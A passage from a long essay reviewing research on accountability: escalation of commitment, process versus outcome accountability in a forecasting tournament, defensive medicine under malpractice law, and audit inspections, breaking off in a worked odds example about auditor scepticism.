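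Earlier attempts also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues report that one study found escalation in simulated managerial decisions, another found none in marketing decisions, and a third found it among German but not Chinese participants. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) tested only participants who had made the choice themselves and then received bad news. Some moved money away from the failing division, and others divided it about equally. Without a group that had inherited the decision, Singer and Singer could not tell whether responsibility had led participants to give the failing division more money than they otherwise would have.

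The two most recent attempts have not settled the matter. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists their outcome as mixed, a label taken from the paper's abstract. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment that partly supported Staw.

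"Cleaning up the big muddy", a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), is more favourable. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more time or money. But it appeared before most of these failed replications, and a meta-analysis overestimates an effect if researchers didn't publish their negative results. It also contains little about accountability. Sleesman and colleagues concluded that researchers had focused on the project and individual psychology and neglected social factors such as the audience.

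Some evidence suggests that people honour sunk costs even with real money at stake. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then exchange it for a plainly better one, yet 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this was due to the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own. But other researchers, cited by Białek and colleagues, found a sunk cost effect when participants read hypothetical stories and the reverse when the same participants made actual choices.

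People sometimes persist with a decision because of what they have already spent on it. It is less certain that personal responsibility makes them more likely to do so, and there is hardly any reliable evidence on whether accountability strengthens or weakens this tendency.

### A disappointing trainee

Most of these experiments involved one decision after one round of bad news, but real projects usually fail gradually. Moser and colleagues therefore asked 76 students to play a manager mentoring a trainee, Max Mayer, through eight stages of a training programme. At each stage the students saw a list of five or six messages, most of them bad ("Mayer's report still missing"). They opened as many as they wanted and then decided whether to keep him. The researchers told one group that a committee had selected Mayer, and told the other two groups that they had selected him themselves. One of those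 two groups also learned that they would have to explain the quality of their decision-making to a committee of experts.

Among students who did not have to face a committee, those who had selected Mayer kept him longer than those who had not, which supports Staw. Moser and colleagues conclude that process accountability weakened this tendency, mainly in the later stages, but they overstate how clearly their statistics show this. One test compared the unaccountable students who had selected Mayer with the other two groups combined, and another checked whether the three groups gave up on him in a predicted order. The difference between the two unaccountable groups could have produced both results even if accountability had no effect.

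Accountability had a clearer effect on what the students read. Those who expected to face the committee were less likely to favour the good news about Mayer. But their instructions also told them to gather information carefully, which might have had the same effect without any committee. The difference was largest in the early stages. Later, students in general became more inclined to open the positive messages. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, had found no such bias in three experiments, and Moser and colleagues think this may be because the bias did not have time to develop.

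Moser and colleagues also identify a way process accountability could prolong a failing project. A manager who has to show that she decided carefully will want more information about the trainee, and she can get it only by keeping him. Each time she keeps him, she makes another decision she may have to defend.

People judged on their decision process may also find encouragement in a loss. Markman and Tetlock compared participants accountable for their decision process with participants accountable only for financial results. The process group put more money into investments that had nearly succeeded and less into investments that had nearly failed. This is sensible if a narrow margin reflects the quality of the investment, but if the margin was luck, a near success can lead people to put more money into a bad investment.

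### Audiences that reward persistence

The insecure administrators in Fox and Staw's experiment may have understood their audience. In *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021), 429 Americans read about a chief executive whose company had completed 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. The executive either paid to finish the product or cut the company's losses. Readers thought the executive who persisted had more integrity and goodwill towards others, but not significantly more ability. They also expected this executive to be funnier, so part of the effect may have come from a better overall impression.

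Dorison and colleagues then tested whether this trust extends to money. Each of 602 participants could send some of a small sum to a partner. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the partner could return a share. Participants sent an average of 60% of the sum to partners they believed had chosen to finish the inferior product, and 47% to partners they believed had chosen to abandon it. The trust was partly deserved, because when 1,589 other people made the choice themselves, those who persisted returned 35% of the money and those who stopped returned 31%.

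A manager who abandons a project may therefore damage her reputation even if she is right. Yet people in the last experiment were no more likely to persist when they knew that their partner would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that participants had absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they followed them even in private. The experiment was also a weak test of accountability. The audience was one stranger on the internet who had no objections and could not ask for an explanation, whereas Fox and Staw's administrators faced a sceptical board and could lose their jobs.

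If stopping damages a manager's reputation, reviewing her reasoning will not remove the temptation to continue unless the reviewers also give her credit for stopping. Another option is to have somebody else make the later decisions. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it (*An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*). A successor has no past choice to defend but may still feel bound by what others have spent. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had gone to trouble and expense to make it.

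### Judging the process or the result

Psychologists have also recommended process accountability for reasons other than reducing escalation. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it improved the calibration of people's probability judgments, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They argued that outcome accountability gives people a reason to be right without telling them how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player. It may also make people so anxious that their thinking becomes rigid. People who are judged on their methods, however, know they will be safe if those methods are defensible.

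Siegel-Jacobs and Yates cautioned that process accountability can encourage people to use irrelevant information. The interview that increased dilution among the students in Tetlock and Boettger's study was a form of process accountability.

The benefit also depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made predictions from several pieces of evidence. According to Patil and colleagues, process accountability produced better judgments when people could work through the evidence analytically, while outcome accountability did better when they had to judge a pattern as a whole. For example, confidence may count in favour of a competent surgeon but against an incompetent one, so a hospital cannot just add points for it. People who must explain each step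 may prefer a method that is easy to describe, even when it does not suit the evidence.

Having to justify a procedure can even introduce an error. Patil and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which this requirement made people susceptible to the decoy effect. For example, a shopper who cannot choose between two cameras may pick the first after seeing a third that is slightly worse than the first in every way. The third camera should not matter, but it gives the shopper an easy reason for the choice.

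People who answer for results, on the other hand, may abandon a good method. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants received a simple rule for a task that depended partly on chance. Those who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow the rule, because they wanted to do better than it allowed. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability encourages people to innovate. Innovation helps only if a better rule exists. When the remaining errors are due to chance, people who try to eliminate them will do worse than if they had followed the rule.

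### The forecasting tournament

Most of this research took place in single laboratory sessions, where participants had little chance to learn from their results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, followed 1,850 people through a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Forecasters gave probabilities for 137 questions and could revise them until each question closed. The questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 and whether a European Union country would have a confirmed case of Ebola before June.

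All 1,850 forecasters took the same 90-minute course, whose advice included looking up how often similar events had happened before and reviewing their past mistakes. The experimenters then randomly assigned each of them to one of three systems. Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted. Under process accountability, forecasters received a monthly score for how they worked. Half of this score was based on activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts, opening news stories and including links in written explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated those explanations. A hybrid system gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

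Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible answers to a question:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A forecaster who gives 75% to the correct answer of a two-option question scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2.

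For each group, the table shows the score of its averaged forecasts and how often people outside the experiment changed their own forecasts after reading a member's explanation.

| System | Brier score of averaged forecasts | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Forecasters who were accountable for results were the most accurate. Their score matches that of someone who always gives about 63% to the correct answer of a two-option question, compared with about 59% for the process group. Among individual forecasters, the difference between these two groups was much smaller, at 0.018 points. That is roughly the difference between giving the correct answer 70% and 68.5%, and it was not significant on another measure of accuracy. Individual forecasters in both groups did equally well on questions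 from early in the season, but the outcome group did better on later ones, which suggests that its members were learning more from experience.

Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Forecasters who expected ratings of their reasoning wrote explanations that were more likely to change a reader's mind. When readers revised their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. An organization that needs its staff to learn from each other might accept slightly lower individual accuracy in exchange for more persuasive explanations.

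Chang and colleagues also report that people who were accountable to nobody did much worse, scoring 0.411. This comparison is less reliable because they did not assign people to that group at random. Its members had mostly heard of the tournament through the press, met fewer entry requirements, and received neither the training nor any feedback. The lack of feedback may explain the gap, but the lack of training probably does not, since outcome-accountable forecasters who had skipped the course scored 0.269, about the same as those who had taken it.

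The outcome and process accountability groups also received different feedback. Forecasters in the outcome group received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those in the process group learned how events turned out, but received their detailed accuracy scores only after the season. Some of the outcome group's advantage may therefore have come from better information about their own mistakes. Dropout also differed. Among people who worked alone, 86% stayed in the tournament under outcome accountability and 78% under process accountability, so the two groups may have ended up with different kinds of forecasters.

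These conditions help to explain why the tournament's results differed from the laboratory's. "Get a hit" is poor advice for a player who bats once, but a player who bats more than a hundred times and soon learns the result of each swing can work out how to improve. Because the tournament's questions were clear and had definite answers, Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well where people have fewer opportunities to learn from feedback. For example, a company may choose one major product in a decade and never find out how the alternative would have sold.

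The tournament also removed most of the reasons for escalation. Forecasters had spent no money on their earlier predictions, and the organizers encouraged them to change their minds. Ignoring bad news only worsened their scores, whereas a manager whose bonus depends on a project has a motive to hide bad news about it. The results are good evidence that being accountable for accuracy improves repeated forecasts, but they do not show whether it would help the manager abandon the unsuccessful product.

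### How a good process becomes a checklist

In all three groups, forecasters who reported using Chang and colleagues' guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to follow them, was the least accurate. One possible reason is that a sign of good work becomes less informative when people receive credit for producing it. In earlier years, forecasters who included many links in their explanations had probably read a lot, but somebody who wants a higher score can add links without reading them. The experimenters limited this by not telling forecasters exactly which activities they counted, but an employer whose staff know the criteria lacks this protection.

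Patil and colleagues describe how the same thing can happen slowly in an organization. A practice becomes standard because it has worked. Newcomers learn it as the way things are done, and eventually follow it without thinking about its purpose. When circumstances change and the practice stops working, following it is still the safest choice for employees, because those who try something else and fail cannot say they followed standard practice. Few people therefore have a reason to find out whether it still works. Meanwhile, records of compliance may improve, particularly if an inspector will read them.

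An employee with a detailed manual knows what their evaluator prefers, much like the subjects in 1989 who knew their partner's politics, while participants in most laboratory experiments have to guess. The tournament's guidelines fell somewhere between these extremes. They suggested questions to ask, but forecasters decided which ones suited a particular problem.

How an employer introduces accountability may matter as much as what it measures. Patil and colleagues write that "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds curious, while a demand that people defend their views sounds like a prosecution. They cite experiments in which close monitoring made people less creative and less trustworthy, apparently because it signalled distrust. They hypothesize that employees who feel competent and have some control over their work will question bad procedures even under process accountability.

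Managers do not always choose between process and outcome accountability based on which works better. In a field study that Patil and colleagues describe, American managers preferred to judge people on results when they distrusted them. Conservatives favoured this for public school teachers, and liberals for corporate managers responsible for equal opportunity in employment. After reading that teachers had manipulated their figures under outcome accountability, liberals blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers on process instead, while conservatives blamed the teachers and wanted stricter targets. These reactions were reversed when the corporate managers had manipulated the figures.

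Some banks already combine the two systems by limiting the risks that investment staff may take and rewarding them for returns within those limits. But people with two goals may focus on one and neglect the other, or delay decisions while trying to satisfy both. Neither problem was apparent in the tournament. Individual forecasters under the hybrid system were about as accurate as those judged only on results, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged only on process. However, Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of process and results, and expect the best balance to depend on how reliably good procedures lead to good results in a given kind of work.

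## Defensive medicine: tests and records made with a lawsuit in mind

Defensive medicine is a form of defensive practice in which doctors depart from sound care mainly because they fear malpractice suits. For example, an emergency doctor who is almost certain that a patient's headache is harmless may still order a brain scan to have a defence ready in case she is sued.

Defensive medicine takes two forms, according to *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, Newswise's summary of a 2005 study by David Studdert and colleagues. In assurance behaviour, doctors supply extra services of little or no medical value, hoping to prevent a bad result, discourage the patient from suing, or persuade a court that they met the standard of care. In avoidance behaviour, they avoid legal risk, for example by giving up trauma surgery or turning away patients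 with complicated illnesses.

Malpractice law resembles process accountability, except that patients sue after bad outcomes. As Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) explain in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a patient who sues in the United States must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of professional standards, and thereby caused an injury that the law can redress. A doctor who met the standard is not liable, however badly the patient fared. But a careless doctor whose patients recover does not have to account for the carelessness.

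The standard of care is usually what other doctors customarily do, so defensive habits can spread. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, gives the example of back pain. Doctors once relied on a thorough history and physical examination to decide who needed a spinal scan. As more doctors order scans to protect themselves, scanning becomes a normal part of the first assessment, and a doctor who omits it departs from custom.

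### Who pays for a missed diagnosis and who pays for a test

Suppose that one in 5,000 patients with a certain kind of headache has a dangerous bleed that only a scan would reveal. The scan costs $500, and finding the bleed would be worth $1 million to the patient. Counting everybody's costs and benefits, the scan is a poor use of money:

expected gain from the scan = $1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 − $500 = −$300

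The doctor's own position is different. A lawsuit over a missed bleed might cost her the equivalent of $100,000 in time, distress and reputation, while ordering the scan takes a minute that is worth $2 to her:

expected gain to the doctor = $100,000 ÷ 5,000 − $2 = $18

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to order a scan even if she earns nothing from it. If the hospital pays her for each scan, she also has a financial reason.

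In *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, the economist Daniel Kessler (1999) traces this mismatch to insurance. Health insurers pay for most tests, so neither doctor nor patient has much reason to economize. Doctors are also insured against malpractice awards, and their premiums depend only weakly on their own record. Malpractice insurance alone could make them too careless, but it does not cover the time and emotional strain of defending a claim. When Kessler was writing, claims took about four years to resolve on average.

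Malpractice suits are common. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite data from 2016 to 2022 in which 31% of American physicians had been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers, although more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment. The share is highest in obstetrics and gynaecology, at nearly 60%, according to American Medical Association (AMA) data from 2022 to 2024 in Radiology Business' *Radiologists among physician specialists facing higher risk of being sued, AMA says*.

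Doctors can learn little from malpractice suits about which precautions are worthwhile. Kessler reports that only 1 in 15 patients injured through negligence received compensation, and that five-sixths of compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Forecasters in the IARPA tournament improved when they received frequent, accurate scores, but doctors rarely get verdicts, which come years late and may be wrong.

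Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes a study by Anupam Jena and colleagues, who found that higher-spending doctors faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. Among internists, the lowest-spending fifth (about $19,000 per hospital admission) had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, compared with 0.3% for the highest-spending fifth (about $39,000). The researchers adjusted for differences in patients, but they could not show that spending caused the difference in risk. Even if it did, a doctor with 100 admissions a year would have to spend an extra $2 million, at others' expense, to reduce her yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points.

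### What doctors report

Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits in May 2003, when malpractice insurance there was expensive and hard to obtain. Of the 824 who replied (a response rate of 65%), 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used clinically unnecessary imaging. Avoidance was also common, since 42% of all respondents had restricted their practice in the previous three years. Doctors who lacked confidence in their insurance, or found the premiums a burden, reported more defensive practice.

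In surveys elsewhere, most doctors also report some defensive practice. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings* reports that 95% of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, had acted defensively at least once in their careers, but a doctor who once ordered a needless test counts towards that figure as much as one who does so every day. In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84% of 211 doctors reported at least one defensive behaviour "sometimes" or more often, but only about a fifth said they usually or always ordered unnecessary tests. Their average across ten behaviours was 2.1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always).

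Asking about individual decisions gives a more useful picture. In *The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services*, Rothberg, Class and colleagues (2014) had 36 doctors at three hospitals rate their own orders from 0 (not at all defensive) to 4 (completely defensive). The doctors rated 4,215 orders for 769 patients and considered 28% of them at least partly defensive, according to ECRI's *Study Highlights Disconnect in Physician Attitudes about Defensive Medicine and Actual Costs* (2014). These accounted for 13% of costs, or $226 of an average $1,695 per patient by the figures in Medical Xpress' *Measuring defensive medicine costs on three hospital services* (2014). Completely defensive orders made up only 2.9% of costs, mostly for extra days in hospital.

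The difference between 13% and 2.9% matters for policy because a doctor who orders a scan partly from fear and partly because it might help would still have a reason to order it without the fear. In an earlier survey that Rothberg and colleagues cite, Massachusetts internists attributed 27% of their CT scans to liability concerns. The doctors in Rothberg's study, who could choose a point between "not at all" and "completely", rated only 2% of radiology as wholly defensive.

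The doctors who wrote the most defensive orders also spent less than the others, so a doctor's sense of acting defensively did not reliably indicate how much care she ordered. Self-ratings can also hide a financial motive. Aaron Carroll, writing for AcademyHealth, points out that many doctors and hospitals earn money from extra tests, and that calling a test defensive gives them a more respectable reason for it. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns against limits on patients' right to sue, calls defensive medicine a myth that hides the roles of workload and revenue.

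*Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (I.M. Matters, 2013) describes a study that compared doctors' fears of lawsuits, taken from a 2008 survey, with nearly 30,000 Medicare claims involving one of three complaints. Medicare is the US public insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that patients whose doctors worried more about lawsuits received more diagnostic tests and more referrals to emergency departments, whether or not their state had adopted the usual malpractice reforms. This is stronger evidence than a survey alone because the data on tests come from the claims. But anxious doctors may order more tests for other reasons, such as a general dislike of uncertainty.

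### What doctors do when the law changes

American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, which gives researchers a natural experiment. They compare what happened in a state that changed its law with what happened over the same years in states that did not:

effect of the reform = change in reforming states − change in other states

If scans became 5 percentage points more common in the reforming states and 7 points more common elsewhere, the estimated effect of the reform is a fall of 2 points. The comparison removes national trends, such as the spread of better scanners. It fails if scan rates in the reforming states would have changed differently even without the reform.

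Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly limited liability, such as caps on damages, reduced hospital spending in the following year by 5 to 9%. Deaths and serious complications did not change appreciably. The savings were larger among patients with the less severe of two heart conditions, for whom the case for intensive treatment was often weaker. They estimated that the extra treatment prompted by liability cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived the year.

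Later researchers had trouble finding savings of that size. The Congressional Budget Office at first found that reforms reduced Medicare's spending on hospital services by 5.2%. When it accounted for hospital prices before Medicare changed its payment system in 1984, the reduction shrank to 1.6% and was no longer statistically significant. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2017) describes this reanalysis, which suggests that some early estimates may reflect changes in payment rather than changes in liability.

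Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina tried a more drastic reform, raising the standard for suing over emergency care from ordinary to gross negligence. This usually meant a patient had to show that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with conscious indifference. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared 3.9 million Medicare visits in these and neighbouring states from 1997 to 2011. It found no reduction in CT or MRI scans, or in hospital admissions, in any of the three reform states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia and did not fall significantly in the other two. The study measured the intensity of care, so it cannot show whether patients' health changed.

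The Texas estimates are precise enough to cast doubt on doctors' own accounts of defensive scanning. In a Massachusetts survey, emergency physicians had called 30% of their CT scans and 19% of their MRI scans defensive. About 23% of the Texas patients had one of these scans. If those percentages applied to Texas and the new law had ended defensive scanning, the share of patients scanned should have fallen by 4 to 7 percentage points. Waxman's best estimate was a rise of 0.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than 1.2 points. Either much less of the scanning was defensive than doctors believed, or the law did little to relieve their fears.

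Damage caps may even lead to more testing. Moghtaderi and colleagues followed about two million Medicare patients a year from 1999 to 2011 and compared nine states that introduced caps on damages for pain and suffering with 20 that had no caps. After the caps, cardiac stress tests became more common, as did CT and MRI scans in most versions of the analysis. Most of these increases were around 4 to 6%. Invasive heart procedures did not increase and may have declined by a similar amount. The researchers found no effect on deaths. They had expected none because the changes in care were modest and mainly concerned patients who might not have needed the test or procedure.

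Moghtaderi and colleagues suggest that the extra tests replaced a more invasive one. To examine a heart, a doctor can start with a stress test or go straight to catheterization, which is more precise but requires threading a tube into the heart. In a companion study, the same group found that after damage caps, doctors started with catheterization less often, and the rise in stress tests made up the difference. Doctors also became much less likely to follow a stress test with catheterization. A doctor who is less afraid of a lawsuit may be more willing to accept an uncertain result and wait. If so, the number of tests is a poor measure of defensive medicine, because a less defensive doctor may order more of the milder ones.

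Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reform and found this inconsistency throughout the literature. Caps on damages for pain and suffering had no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the service that doctors most often describe as defensive. Across all types of reform, studies of intensive obstetric procedures found ten reductions, ten increases and 30 nonsignificant results. The evidence for savings was better in other kinds of care. Several studies found fewer heart procedures or antibiotic prescriptions after caps, usually without worse results for patients, and the reviewers infer that some of the earlier treatment had been defensive. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in limiting liability, funded the review. Counting results also gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large one, a problem the reviewers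 acknowledge.

### Patients who cannot sue

Under federal law, active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families can, and so can service members treated at a civilian hospital. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used these rules to study what happens when doctors face no threat of a lawsuit. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2018) summarizes their work.

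Frakes and Gruber examined hospital care in a military health system that served nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Active-duty patients could sue over care at civilian hospitals but not at base hospitals, so Frakes and Gruber compared the care they received in the two settings. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways, they subtracted the corresponding difference for family members and retirees, who could sue in either place. They also studied the closure of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian ones. By either method, patients who could not sue received about 5% less care in total. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients died sooner or returned to hospital more often, but they do not consider the question settled.

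This is the strongest evidence that fear of lawsuits increases testing, since the comparison involves both types of patient and both types of hospital. It may not transfer to other hospitals, because service members are healthier than most people and military doctors are more often salaried, so they lose less income when they omit a test. However, in a later study of births that Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, Frakes and Gruber found that the immunity increased caesarean sections, even though researchers often treat them as a sign of defensive practice.

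The military result is compatible with the weak effects of state reforms if doctors mainly fear the lawsuit itself. A cap on damages limits an award that the doctor's insurer would usually pay, but she still faces years of litigation. Kessler's estimates for elderly heart patients support this explanation. He calculated that reducing the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6%, and that resolving claims six months sooner would reduce hospital costs by 2.8%. These figures are projections, as no state had tried the first reform.

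That explanation doesn't easily account for the emergency departments, where the new standard should have discouraged many people from suing. Doctors there may not have trusted the law to protect them. They may also have kept scanning because their colleagues did, their patients expected it, or their hospitals earned money from it. Removing the threat that helped make a precaution routine may not be enough to end it.

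### Whether some pressure protects patients

Lawsuits are supposed to make medicine safer. Kessler cites a study of New York hospitals in 1984 in which nearly 4% of admissions involved an injury from medical care, and about a quarter of those injuries were due to negligence. If the threat of a lawsuit prevented many such injuries, patients should do worse when states weaken that threat.

Most studies in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found no such deterioration, but one found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps on damages for pain and suffering, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. A third linked caps on punitive damages, which juries award as punishment, to more injuries to mothers and babies during delivery. Many researchers measure quality by death rates, which depend on much besides the doctor's care and could miss a modest rise in errors.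 The evidence therefore suggests that states can limit damages without serious harm to most patients, but it gives weaker support for abolishing liability.

*Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* makes a similar distinction in estimating that defensive medicine accounts for 8 to 20% of Medicare costs, depending on how far doctors' fear of malpractice claims is assumed to fall. The highest figure assumes that they have no such fear, which the paper describes as undesirable because doctors need some outside incentive to avoid errors. Like the survey matched to Medicare claims, it relies on an association between fear and spending, so its figures may be too high.

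Other estimates are much lower. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* cites a calculation of $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, out of $55.6 billion for the entire liability system. Some authors quote the $55.6 billion as the cost of defensive medicine alone. Carroll calculated in 2014 that Rothberg's figure of 2.9% would come to about $78 billion if it applied to all American health spending, but that figure comes from 36 doctors in one hospital system. Liability reform would save only part of any of these sums. According to RevCycleIntelligence, the Congressional Budget Office projected in 2009 that an aggressive package of reforms would reduce costs by 0.3%.

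*Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* compares places and years by how often patients filed claims. It reports that emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain where claims were more frequent. Such admissions are a plausible sign of defensive medicine, because few of these patients are in immediate danger. But both claims and admissions declined between 2008 and 2017, so other changes over the decade may explain some of the association.

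The pressure on doctors may now be growing again. Medical Economics (2026) reported that 13.7% of malpractice insurance premiums rose in 2018, almost 50% in 2024 and nearly 40% in 2025. Henry (2025), in *With noneconomic-damage caps lifted, medical liability rates jump*, describes a study that found large and lasting increases in premiums after courts in Illinois and Georgia struck down damage caps. Henry was writing for the AMA, which campaigns for such caps, and Courtemanche and Garuccio found mixed evidence on whether introducing a cap lowers premiums. Higher premiums do not show that doctors are ordering more tests, but the Pennsylvania survey gives some reason to expect it, since doctors who found their premiums burdensome reported more defensive practice.

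### Defensive records

A doctor can also protect herself by writing longer notes. If a claim takes four years to resolve, she may remember little about the patient, and her notes become the main evidence of what she considered and why. A sentence recording that the patient had no weakness in the legs may protect her even if it doesn't help the next doctor.

In *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia*, 16.5% of 236 surgeons said they often wrote excessively in patients' charts, 33.9% said they rarely did, and 49.6% said they never did. More surgeons reported doing this often than any other defensive act, including avoiding high-risk procedures (11%) and ordering more tests than necessary (6.4%). In *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, emergency physicians in Türkiye also named fuller documentation among their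 most frequent defensive practices, along with more imaging, more consultations and a greater emphasis on informed consent.

Fuller notes can be useful. When a doctor records why she decided against a scan, she helps her colleagues, and writing down the reason may lead her to notice a gap in it. The harm comes from text that nobody needs for the patient's care. Such text is easy to produce, especially in an electronic record, where a doctor can insert a standard paragraph or copy yesterday's note into today's. Like the unnecessary scan, it protects the doctor but mostly burdens other people, in this case the colleagues who must later search through it.

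Liability is only one reason for long notes. Insurers and public programmes use the record to check what they are paying for, so hospitals have a financial reason to make doctors document every part of an examination. Doctors also copy text to save time, which can make a record longer. Long notes look much the same whatever the reason for them, and the two surveys, which asked doctors about their own behaviour, cannot show how much each reason contributes. A better test would be to compare notes about military patients who can sue with notes about those who cannot, because the same doctors on a base treat both groups and use the same software.

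The surveys also did not measure whether readers miss important facts in longer records. Even a doctor who finds the important fact may give it too little weight because of dilution. The evidence for dilution comes mainly from students and auditors, so the risk to patients is still a hypothesis. If it is real, a later doctor who expects to answer for her own diagnosis may be particularly reluctant to ignore what an earlier doctor wrote only for a court.

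## Auditors who work for the inspector

Auditors keep a file largely so that other people can check their work, whereas doctors write notes mainly to help treat a patient. Auditors examine a company's accounts and tell investors whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to mislead someone who relies on them. Investors see only the finished opinion, which reads much the same whether the audit was careful or careless, so they depend on others to judge the auditor.

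### What each audience can see

The client company pays for the audit. Its managers see the bill and the auditors' document requests and proposed corrections, but not normally the audit file. Supervisors at the audit firm review the file, compare the hours worked with the budget, and can question junior staff during the audit. Public inspectors arrive after the firm has issued its opinion. Courts usually get involved even later, after a fraud or a bankruptcy, when judges and jurors already know what the auditors missed.

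These audiences want different things. Spending an extra week on a suspicious account irritates the client and takes the audit over budget, but if the auditors don't, a court may later ask why.

In the United States, inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains. Inspectors select most audits for review because the audits look risky, and select some at random. Under the PCAOB's published procedures for 2019, they review the working papers for selected parts of an audit and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may read more of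 the file before writing it up.

Inspectors can ask auditors to explain their reasoning, but the written record counts for more. Under US auditing standards, an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive evidence by itself that the auditor did the work. An auditor who thinks hard about a doubtful estimate but writes down little may therefore fare worse in an inspection than one who thinks less and records every step. When time is short, this gives auditors a reason to spend less time looking for misstatements and more time documenting that they followed procedures.

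The most serious inspection findings, listed in Part I.A of a firm's public report, are that the firm issued its opinion without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated. The accounting professors Ira Solomon and Mark Peecher have objected to the PCAOB's use of the term "audit failure" for these cases, according to Freeman News, from Tulane University's business school. The term traditionally meant that an auditor had approved materially misleading accounts.

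Audit deficiencies are much more common than restatements of accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement among the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025, while about 39 of those audits had a Part I.A deficiency. The Center represents the audit industry and has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless. An auditor who skips a necessary test has done bad work even if the client's accounts turn out to be accurate, and a regulator can reasonably object before anyone loses money.

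### Scepticism that finds nothing

Auditing standards require professional scepticism, an attitude that combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of the evidence. Nolder and Kadous (2018) report in *Grounding the professional skepticism construct in mindset and attitude theory* that inspectors around the world often identify a lack of scepticism as a root cause of audit deficiencies. Scepticism is hard to reward because most accounts are not materially wrong, so investigating even a well-founded suspicion usually uncovers no material error.

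For instance, if one account in 50 is materially misstated, the odds of a misstatement are 1 to 49. An auditor then notices a warning sign that is eight times as common in misstated accounts as in sound ones:

odds after the warning sign = 1/49 × 8 ≈ 0.16

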